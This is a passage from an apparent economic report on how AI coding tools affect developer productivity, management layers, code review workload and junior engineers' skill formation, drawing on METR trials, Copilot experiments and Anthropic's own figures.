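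Rajan and Wulf thought that chief executives were delegating more, since division heads who moved closer to the top also received more pay tied to long-term results. Wulf later concluded differently, presenting evidence in *The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised* (2012) that chief executives who remove layers can end up making more of the decisions themselves. That evidence conflicts with Jassy's promise that fewer managers would bring decisions closer to the front line, and with Dorsey and Botha's expectation of the same at Block.

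The more recent cause is hiring during the pandemic. Amazon had 798,000 employees in December 2019 and about 1.55 million in 2025. Most of them work in warehouses and deliveries, so the doubling is weak evidence of office hiring. But Amazon also cut 27,000 corporate jobs in 2022 and 2023, when AI tools could do far less of an engineer's or manager's work. Other firms had different reasons. Intel was losing money and falling behind other chipmakers in 2025 when, HR Dive reported, it planned to cut more than a fifth of its workforce and also targeted middle managers.

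A company that thins its management in 2026 may be continuing a forty-year trend, undoing the hiring of 2021, saving money or replacing people with software. All four produce the same announcement and the same change in the ratio of managers to other staff. But a company that has only corrected its earlier hiring should stop cutting once it is back to a normal size, whereas a company whose AI keeps improving should be able to continue.

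### AI as a pretext

Executives announcing layoffs have an obvious reason to mention AI. It lets them present the cuts as a plan instead of admitting they hired too many people, and investors who have paid for a great deal of AI want to hear that it is saving money. Amazon's first large round of layoffs gives some support to the suspicion that executives mention AI for these reasons. The company's message to staff brought up AI to explain why a successful business was cutting jobs, but within two days its chief executive said AI was not the cause.

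But Jassy denied the role of AI on a call with investors, the people the AI story is supposed to impress, even though his company sells AI services. His denial doesn't fit the view that executives simply use AI as a pretext for cuts. Executives also have reasons to keep quiet about AI, because employees who expect it to replace them may leave or refuse to help introduce it, and politicians may take an interest.

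US employers rarely cited AI as a reason for job cuts at that time. Roytburg reports figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements. Employers announced 946,000 job cuts in the first nine months of 2025 and explicitly attributed just over 17,000 of them, less than 2 per cent, to AI. They linked another 20,000 to automation and other technological changes. These figures predate the cuts at Amazon and Block. Employers may also overstate or understate AI's role, so the figures do not measure how many of the 946,000 jobs AI affected.

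A stronger reply to the charge of pretext is that a company can sincerely cut jobs because of AI before AI can do them. Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw many companies "preemptively holding the line" on hiring in the hope of having smaller workforces later. The e-commerce company Shopify told its staff that anyone asking for a new position must explain why AI could not do the job. Jassy's 2025 memo is consistent with this, since he expected savings within a few years. A company that expects to need fewer people in 2028 may prefer to start cutting early, especially if it already thinks it has too many layers of management.

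It is too early to call such a cut displacement, because nothing has taken over the work yet, though it would be unfair to call it a pretext. If the forecast was right and the tools arrive on time, the cut will become displacement, and the company will seem only to have acted early. If they don't, the company will have to hire again, drop some of the work, or leave it to the remaining staff. The employees in Korn Ferry's survey who feel directionless may work at companies that chose the last option.

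Spending on AI can also lead to job losses by taking money that would otherwise go to salaries. Jassy expected Amazon to make $220 billion of capital investments in 2026, and said that even this would not meet customers' demand for computing power. Savings from the layoffs cannot have covered much of that sum. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year, cutting them all would save $7.5 billion a year, or about 3.4 per cent of the planned investment. This estimate is consistent with Jassy's statement that the October cuts were not really about money. A smaller company that wants to buy AI services out of its existing budget might have to cut jobs to do so, because payroll may be the only large expense it can reduce.

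## Trials of how much AI tools speed up developers

Amazon's Bedrock rewrite and Block's count of code changes do not show what the same engineers would have done without AI. A randomised controlled trial can show this, because it randomly assigns which developers use AI, or which tasks they use it for. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial in early 2025 and found that AI made experienced developers slower. It began a larger trial that August, but the trial broke down because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

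### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

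Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet as the model. They recorded their screens and reported their hours, including time spent on corrections after another developer reviewed the code.

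Because each task was listed before the coin toss, developers could not appear more productive by splitting a task in two or writing longer code. Tasks with AI took 34 per cent longer on average, but judging by the forecasts, they were also slightly harder. After the researchers used the forecasts to adjust for this chance difference, tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer. The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so the true slowdown could have been very small or large.

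The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts did worse. Economists predicted a 39 per cent cut and machine-learning researchers predicted 38 per cent. The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, and misjudged only the effect of AI. This is a reason to be wary when a company reports that its engineers feel much faster.

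Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their own code extremely well, which left less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions and spent 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
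- The AI lacked knowledge that the developers had but had never written down.

The researchers found evidence against six other possible factors, including cheating and the use of outdated models. The other nine remained unclear, and the trial, with only 16 developers, was too small to establish how much any single factor mattered. One unclear factor was that some developers found working with AI less tiring, even if it was slower. An employer who pays by the hour might object to that trade even if developers reasonably accept it.

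The 19 per cent figure applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues expected better tools to change the result, and thought AI might already help in small new projects or unfamiliar code. The figure is therefore poor evidence about the agents that companies use in late 2026. The gap between what developers believed and the measured times is more likely to have lasted, since newer models don't make it easier to guess how long a task would have taken without them.

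### Why the second trial broke down

For the second trial, METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, many from smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and that a growing number of developers refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers from taking part.

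Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. All ten take 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, a saving of 30 per cent. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks AI speeds up from a trial, the remaining eight take 32 hours without AI and 26 with it, so the trial would show a saving of only 19 per cent even if it were perfectly run. If the developer withholds all four, it would show no saving. A trial that loses the developers who gain most from AI also underestimates the saving.

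In METR's estimates, a negative number means that tasks took less time with AI.

| Trial and group | Change in time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR thinks its estimates probably understate AI's benefit and that developers were probably faster by early 2026 than a year before. But it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. Much of its confidence comes from conversations with the developers, whose earlier estimates had been badly wrong.

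An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some support to METR's view of the bias. It estimates time savings of 6 per cent across all tasks and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers can partly predict which tasks AI will speed up, withholding those tasks lowers the estimate.

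METR also had trouble measuring how long tasks took. Some developers worked on something else while they waited for an agent, so it was unclear how many hours they had spent on each task. Others were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

The refusals suggest that developers find AI useful, because people rarely turn down paid work to keep a tool they consider useless. But the first trial showed that developers can like a tool that slows them down. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second design would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the coin toss, but even fewer would probably agree to work without AI for the whole trial.

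### The field experiments at large firms

Earlier experiments inside companies had found clear gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, combined three of them, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. In 2022 and 2023, each company gave a randomly chosen group of its developers access to GitHub Copilot before the rest. At that time, Copilot only completed code as developers typed.

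Cui and colleagues counted pull requests rather than timing tasks. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that another developer usually reviews before they become part of the main code. Developers who used Copilot completed 26 per cent more of them a week, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 per cent.

The interval is wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the share to 42.5 per cent. The researchers compared everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not, because developers keen enough to sign up may be more productive anyway. They then scaled up the difference to estimate the gain per user. For example, if an offer leads 40 per cent of a group to use the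 tool and the whole group's output rises by 10 per cent, the gain per user is 25 per cent. This scaling also magnifies the noise in the estimate, which widens the interval.

Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. This finding is more consistent with METR's first result than the headline figures suggest. A tool that suggests the next few lines of code saves a new employee from having to search or ask a colleague, which someone with five years on the same project seldom needs to do. The studies also differ in tools, tasks and measures, so experience is only one possible reason for the gap between their results.

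The Microsoft experiment also ended early, in April 2023, because developers without Copilot had heard about such tools and were asking for access. METR had the same problem, more severely, two years later.

### Time, tasks and lines of code

A company could truthfully report very different gains from the same AI tool, depending on what it measures. For example, a developer without AI might finish eight changes in a 40-hour week, at five hours and 100 lines of code each. With AI, each change takes four hours, so the developer finishes ten. The AI writes twice as many lines for the same function, and the developer now submits half of the changes in two parts. Time per change falls by 20 per cent and useful output rises by 25 per cent, but pull requests rise by 88 per cent, from 8 to 15, and lines of code rise by 150 per cent, from 800 to 2,000.

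Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, looked at the 10 developers in METR's first trial who had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that did not. Their finished tasks contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines of code when AI was allowed. At Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83, developers who took 19 per cent longer would still have produced about 54 per cent more lines an hour, so counting lines would have made the slowdown look like a large gain in productivity. Kwa still thinks coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, based on an eightfold rise in the code they merge, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

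Time savings are hard to measure because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In an example from METR (2026), an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The same work now takes six hours, a productivity gain of 33 per cent. But the engineer keeps working eight hours, and writes the same four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without AI, so measured this way the gain is 50 per cent. Under METR's assumptions, the gain in the value of the work lies between the two figures.

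The two measures differ more as AI improves. They can be as far apart as 67 and 200 per cent if a pull request that took five hours now takes one. People also start doing things only because AI has made them quick, such as building an elaborate dashboard for data they look at once. The dashboard might have taken a week by hand, but it isn't worth a week's pay.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 to try to separate AI's effect on speed from its effect on value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question (METR, 2026). Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had let them produce 1.3 times as much value in March 2025, when METR's first trial was finding a slowdown among a different group of developers. METR's own staff, who know about that trial,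 reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more willing to answer.

Researchers have not agreed on a better measure. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, November 2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five of them.

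### Coding agents in 2026

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the most informative study of agents so far, measures several stages of developers' work. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The tools were not assigned at random, so the researchers matched each developer who adopted one with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They used the earlier date because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

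The table shows the average rise in each developer's weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of edits, and a release is a finished version for users.

| Stage of work | Autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
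| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work by themselves for long periods brings the total increase to 180 per cent for commits but only about 30 per cent for releases.

Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, in which case their activity would rise even if the tool had no effect. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Activity jumped when developers adopted them, then fell back to roughly its old level for one and to 23 per cent above it for the other. Busy periods could therefore explain part of the 109 per cent rise in commits, but probably not most of it.

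The percentages also give a lot of weight to people who write little code. Among the least active quarter of developers, agents raised commits by 217 per cent, but from a base of 0.4 a week, so the gain was less than one extra commit. The most active quarter gained 62 per cent from a base of 20.7, or about 13 extra commits a week. An employer of full-time developers should expect a gain closer to 62 per cent. The result for releases is less solid than it looks in the table, because the rise was 29 per cent for users of Claude Code and close to zero for users of two rival agents.

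To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human effort. They fitted a formula to the autocomplete results. If AI multiplies output at one stage by A and people put in the same effort as before at the next, output there is multiplied by

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

As A grows without limit, the first term disappears and the result approaches 1.59, so unlimited lines of code would raise the number of files changed by at most 59 per cent. Applying the formula at all five steps from lines to releases gives an estimate that an AI that could write unlimited code but do nothing else would increase releases by only about 9 per cent. Agents do better because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The formula simplifies by assuming that people don't move their time from writing code to checking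 it, although software teams are already making that shift.

The data run only to March 2026 and cover public projects, so they exclude the latest models and most company software. The gain for early users of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model in November 2025, which suggests that today's gains are larger.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the introduction at Microsoft of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers run by typing commands. Developers who started using them in early January merged 24 per cent more pull requests over the next four months than the researchers estimated they would have merged without them (interval 14.5 to 33.7 per cent). Microsoft's developers already had older AI tools, so this is the gain from adding agents to those tools. The gain did not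 clearly fade, whereas an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects found that the gain disappeared within about three months.

Developers at Microsoft chose whether to use the agents, and the three researchers work for the company, which sells one of the two agents. They repeated their analysis with a false starting date in October 2025 and found no effect, which suggests that differences already present then don't explain the result. This check can't rule out that adopters happened to get busier in January. Junior developers and the more senior managers who still wrote code both gained more than mid-level developers, a less simple pattern than in the Copilot experiments.

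### From speed to jobs

A gain in output per developer does not by itself determine how many developers a company needs. Suppose a software company has 100 developers and AI lets each produce 30 per cent more, about the rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues estimate for the three generations of tools combined. The company would then need about 77 developers (100 / 1.3) to produce the same amount of software as before. If its managers mistook the 180 per cent rise in commits for a rise in output, they would conclude that 36 were enough.

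But cheaper software may attract more customers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Assume that developers' pay is the company's only cost, that pay stays the same, and that the company passes the whole saving on to customers. The price then falls by 23 per cent, and with an elasticity of e the company needs

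100 × 1.3^(e − 1)

developers.

| Elasticity of demand | Software sold (100 before AI) | Developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 88 |
| 1 | 130 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 148 | 114 |
| 2 | 169 | 130 |

The same tool eliminates 23 jobs in the first row and adds 30 in the last. Employment rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

Real companies need a higher elasticity than that, because they also pay for computers, sales staff and the AI itself. If developers' pay is half of the total cost, a 30 per cent gain in their output lowers the price by only about 12 per cent, and the company hires more developers only if the elasticity exceeds 2.1. If the company keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall, and it needs only 77 developers unless it finds new projects for the others. A single company can also grow by taking customers from its rivals, but then some of the jobs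 it adds are lost at those rivals.

Demirer and colleagues found that 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps came out each month before agents became widespread, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps did not rise, judging by the number of ratings in their first three months, which may mean that demand did not grow with supply. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79 to 86 per cent.

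This suggests that demand for consumer apps is limited, probably because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. It is weaker evidence about the effect of price, since many apps were already free. Business software may be different. A company that has put off projects for years because of their cost might start many of them once they cost 23 per cent less, and programs that companies write for their own use never appear in an app store.

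## How software teams divide work once AI writes code

Besides writing code, developers review colleagues' changes, answer questions and decide who will fix what. An AI tool that speeds up only the writing can still change how much of this other work there is and who does it. Some of the longest-running evidence comes from open-source projects, where GitHub gave some developers free access to Copilot in 2022 and charged others.

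### Free Copilot for some open-source developers

*Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2025) studied 50,032 developers who maintain popular open-source projects. Maintainers can change a project's code directly and decide which changes from outsiders to accept. When GitHub began charging for Copilot in June 2022, it offered the tool free to maintainers of projects above a cut-off in its private ranking. GitHub published neither the ranking method nor the cut-off, so developers had to apply to find out whether they qualified.

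Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead, because keen developers are more likely to use the tools. But nobody could aim for the secret cut-off, so projects just above it should closely resemble projects just below it. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore focused on maintainers within 100 places of the cut-off on either side. If the two groups' work differs abruptly at the cut-off, free access is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

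The researchers counted actions on GitHub, not hours. Coding included uploading changes and starting new projects, while project management included handling reported problems, assigning them to people and reviewing others' code. Free access raised coding's share of all activity by 5.4 percentage points, or about an eighth, and lowered project management's share by 10 points, or about a quarter. Both effects weakened after the first nine months but were still present after two years.

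Developers with free access to Copilot also worked in smaller groups. Their projects had 17 fewer other contributors than the usual 22, and they tried 15 more projects that were new to them. They uploaded more changes directly, asked for fewer reviews and assigned fewer problems to other people. The researchers think developers were asking Copilot questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague.

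Less able developers changed most, judging by their years on GitHub, followers, badges and how central they were to their projects. These are rough measures of ability. Eastwood, in *Generative AI changes how employees spend their time*, calls this group "junior developers", but few of them can have been beginners, because everyone in the sample maintained a popular project.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. Free access raised the share of developers who used Copilot at all by only about 6 points, from 10 to 16 per cent. Even if those 16 per cent had each done an average amount of project management, about 40 per cent of their activity, and had stopped completely because of Copilot, the average for the whole group would have fallen by only about 6.5 points. Hoffmann and colleagues found a fall of 10. They think they undercounted Copilot use, partly because their data left out company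 licences, but free access gives no reason to expect more of those licences on one side of the cut-off than on the other. Some maintainers may have had less to manage because a colleague on the same project used Copilot. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size because the researchers also found it with two other methods.

### From less coordination to fewer managers

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies. In Garicano's model, developers who get answers from Copilot ask their managers fewer questions, so each manager can support more developers. Smaller groups would also leave coordinators with far less to do. A project with 23 contributors has 253 pairs of people who might duplicate or break each other's work, while one with 6 has only 15.

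Volunteers, however, can shrink their group by moving to a smaller project, while an engineer at a bank has to keep working with 17 colleagues if the payment system still depends on their code. Maintainers also manage projects largely by answering requests from strangers, whereas a manager in a firm has to meet deadlines, divide a budget and keep a team together.

Firms also adopt AI differently from open-source developers. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) found that companies that buy Copilot generally give it to most of their technical staff. Only about one in six of the open-source developers used it in the first year. A lone user may gain free time, but if everyone on a team produces more code, they also have more to review.

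The results were similar for developers who used a company email address, which is some evidence that they apply to employees. But these developers were still working on public projects, and the researchers never observed managers' workloads or firms' reporting lines. Nearly half of all Copilot use came in weeks when the developer had no public activity, so the researchers could not see much of the paid work that matters most for this question.

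### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They had much stronger tools than the Copilot of 2022. On average, they said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28 and 20 per cent a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They handed over tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and mostly kept design decisions for themselves.

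These percentages are rough. Employees answering Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose from bands 20 percentage points wide. Anthropic also asked for their names, which gave them a reason to rate their employer's product favorably. About half of the respondents answered a general invitation on Slack, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

Usage records, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show engineers stepping in less often. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude Code took without human input in a session rose from an average of about 10 to 21, and the average number of messages from the engineer fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

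Several engineers described their job as managing AI agents, and one estimated that they now spent over 70 per cent of their work reviewing and revising code. Claude had also become the first place to take a question. One employee sent it 80 to 90 per cent of their questions, and a senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came by less often. If this is typical, Claude now does part of a team leader's job, although about half of those interviewed said they worked with colleagues as much as before.

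Respondents also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. It included small repairs and internal tools that had never been worth an engineer's time. This work did not directly displace anyone.

### Forty-five times as much code

As Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, it gave investors far larger numbers. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's filing, gives the two figures about code in the table below. The estimate of how much research Claude leads comes from a post Anthropic published in September.

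| Figure | How Anthropic produced it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 | Share of the contributions to its code | Who decided what to build and checked the result |
| Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024 | Code contributed per engineer per day, divided by the 2024 average | Whether the code was useful |
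| Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Ratings by Anthropic's own models | Human supervision of that work |

The share of code written by AI depends heavily on which code is counted. In October 2025 Dario Amodei said that Claude wrote 90 per cent of the code for most of Anthropic's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the figure for the whole company closer to 50 per cent of the lines that engineers merged into the main code. By its estimate, the share came near 90 per cent only if the count included code such as scripts run once and thrown away. By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80 per cent of merged code, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026), so a figure above 90 per cent in September is plausible even if only merged code is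 counted.

The first two figures in the table are also consistent only if Claude's share was well above 90 per cent. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and now contributes 4,500, a 90 per cent share for Claude would leave 450 lines written by hand, more than four times as many as before. For engineers to write no more by hand than they used to, Claude's share would have to be about 98 per cent.

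Code volume has grown much faster than research. In August 2026, in the middle of the quarter with the 45-fold increase, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes the company's risk report). Both statements can be true. If a share s of a job becomes A times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

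1 / (1 − s + s/A).

Suppose that writing code took up half of a researcher's job and becomes 45 times faster. The whole job is then only 1.96 times faster, and about 98 per cent of the remaining time goes to everything else, such as choosing experiments, waiting for results and checking code. The gap between the increase in code and the increase in useful work may be wider, because much of the extra code may be of little use. For example, agents can produce long tests, rewrite old files or build four versions of a feature so that an engineer can choose one.

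The 26 per cent estimate comes closer to measuring who is in charge, but Anthropic's models were in effect judging the work of models from the same family. A model might credit an agent with a plan that an engineer had suggested in conversation the day before. Researchers could check the estimate by rating the same projects without seeing the model's answers. Even an accurate figure would not mean that Claude did the work of 26 per cent of the staff, because people still supervised it and some of the projects might never have started without it.

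Amodei argued in October 2025 that a company whose AI writes 90 per cent of its code usually needs just as many engineers, who move to review, supervision and the hardest problems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing a filing, put Anthropic's workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. That total combines engineers with all other staff, so it cannot confirm Amodei's claim, and it does not show how many people report to each manager.

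Even a full breakdown would be a poor guide to other firms. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. A company growing that fast could automate most of what its engineers used to do and still need more of them, while an insurer that needs only slightly more software each year might not.

The 2025 questionnaire asked respondents how many people reported to them, so Anthropic could compare managers with individual contributors if it repeated the survey. It would be useful to know whether managers now spend less time answering questions and whether they have taken on more reports as a result.

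### The work that grows when code is cheap

Somebody has to review new code, test it, combine it with the rest of the system and repair it when it fails. By June 2026 human review had become the main bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Companies that sell software for checking code or measuring developers report much the same problem among their customers. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* quotes data from one of these vendors, in which developers using AI merged 98 per cent more pull requests but their companies delivered software no faster. With that increase, a team that used to merge 40 pull requests a week, each taking half an hour to review, would need nearly 40 hours of review instead of 20. The vendors benefit when customers worry about this problem, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to exaggerate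 it.

DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about speed and failures. In 2024 it found that teams that used more AI delivered software more slowly. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that they delivered it faster, which suggests that many teams had learned to handle the extra code. But teams that used more AI still had more releases that failed or needed urgent repairs. These are associations in what people reported about their own teams. A team under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and have more failed releases.

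In 2026 DORA published another report, on the financial return from AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026), a blog post, cites three of its figures: incidents per pull request rose by 242 per cent, monthly incidents rose by nearly 60 per cent, and the share of changes that fail rose from 5 to 6 per cent in DORA's model. The first two figures can't describe the same teams. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by only 60 per cent, pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but DORA's report links AI to more work getting done.

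The other two figures are compatible. A team that makes 100 changes a month, of which 5 per cent fail, has 5 failures to repair. If AI helps the team make 133 changes and 6 per cent fail, it has about 8 failures to repair, an increase of 60 per cent. Most of that increase comes from the larger number of changes, so a team's repair work can grow substantially even when AI's code is almost as reliable as a person's.

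Evidence on the quality of the code is mixed. He, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but this gain soon faded. Automated checks for likely problems produced about 30 per cent more warnings, and the code became about 40 per cent more complex. Both increases lasted and, the researchers concluded, later helped to slow the projects down. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, found about a third fewer critical security flaws in projects whose maintainers could use Copilot for free.

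The tools may explain some of the difference. In 2022, Copilot suggested a few lines at a time to experienced maintainers, who could reject each suggestion, while Cursor's agent could change many files at once. Engineers can now also tell an agent to simplify old code and clear its warnings, a job that teams used to postpone for years. The Cursor results therefore suggest what happens when code grows faster than anyone tidies it, but they are weaker evidence that current agents inevitably have this effect on a project.

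### How many agents one engineer can supervise

By spring 2026 the average user of Claude Code was spending 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Developers who work this way divide a job into tasks, assign them to agents and check the results, much as a team leader does. The time it takes to check is their main limit.

Suppose an AI agent completes 8 changes a day and each takes an engineer 15 minutes to review. At 2 hours of review per agent, an engineer with 6 hours for reviewing can supervise 3 agents. If another AI system can reliably approve three-quarters of the changes, each agent needs only half an hour of review, and the same engineer can supervise 12. The number of engineers a company needs may then depend more on how much AI-written code it is willing to release without human review than on how fast AI writes it.

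At Block, AI already reviews most proposed changes. An AI reviewer may overlook the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Anthropic's shop, was a weak check on Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, partly because both ran on the same model. Testing the finished program is a better safeguard because it shows whether a payment, for example, actually goes through, but somebody still has to think of the situations worth testing.

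Engineers who supervise agents take on some of a middle manager's tasks without the title. Managers of people still have to set pay, persuade staff to stay and support them through difficult periods, which agents don't need. But they will have fewer people to manage if three engineers with agents can do the work of ten.

### Learning to check code without writing it

To supervise an agent well, an engineer has to be able to spot its mistakes, and most of today's engineers learned to do that by writing and repairing code themselves. One of Anthropic's engineers said that Claude once proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the kind a talented junior might suggest, and that it took experience to see the danger.

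In their Anthropic study *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether people still learn when AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly chose who could use an AI assistant. Everyone completed two short programming tasks with Trio and then took a quiz on it without AI.

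In this experiment, the programmers who had used AI learned less, scoring 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for those who had worked without it. With so few participants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which is finding out why a program fails. This is worrying because people who supervise agents need to debug more than they need to type code quickly. However, some people in the AI group learned well. Those who asked the assistant to explain its code, or asked only about concepts, scored much higher than those who let it do the work. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may simply have been more interested in Trio.

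*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles without AI, then with AI available on request, and then without it again. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. After accounting for this effort and initial ability, the researchers found no clear difference based on how often people asked for help. If this holds for programming, a company that wants to protect its juniors' skills should care more about whether they attempt a problem first than about how many questions they ask.

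Shen and Tamkin's experiment covered one short session with a chat assistant, so it can't show how much a junior engineer knows after two years of working with agents. It also didn't test whether people who forget one library become worse engineers. Frank Nagle, who worked on the Copilot study, argued in a Fortune article that replacing junior employees with AI to cut costs is a "profound strategic error". Eastwood, who reports Nagle's argument, adds that AI can help junior employees build skills and take on responsibilities sooner. The Copilot study found that developers tried more programming languages when they had free access to Copilot, but they could have used those languages with AI's help without learning them.

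Most companies would not notice if their junior engineers stopped learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data from AI tools record the work people complete with their existing skills, but show much less about the skills they are gaining. A junior engineer who merges twice as many changes looks successful in those data even if they understand none of them.

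A company could test whether its engineers can still repair a broken program without AI by giving them one once or twice a year. It could also reserve some real tasks for juniors to attempt alone, and ask them to explain an agent's code before they merge it. Half a day a week of this practice would take a tenth of a junior's time. Somebody would have to insist on it when a deadline is close, and that has usually been a middle manager's job.

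## Payroll records: which software engineers are losing work

Junior engineers can learn to check an agent's code only if somebody hires them, and payroll records suggest that US companies are hiring fewer of them. The records come from ADP, which runs the payroll for employers of more than 26 million people. In August 2025 three Stanford economists, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, used the records to show that young workers were losing work in the occupations where AI can do the most. Their paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) extends the study to June 2026. The title refers to the canaries that warned miners of gas, because the economists think young workers may be giving a similar early warning about AI.

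### What the payroll records contain

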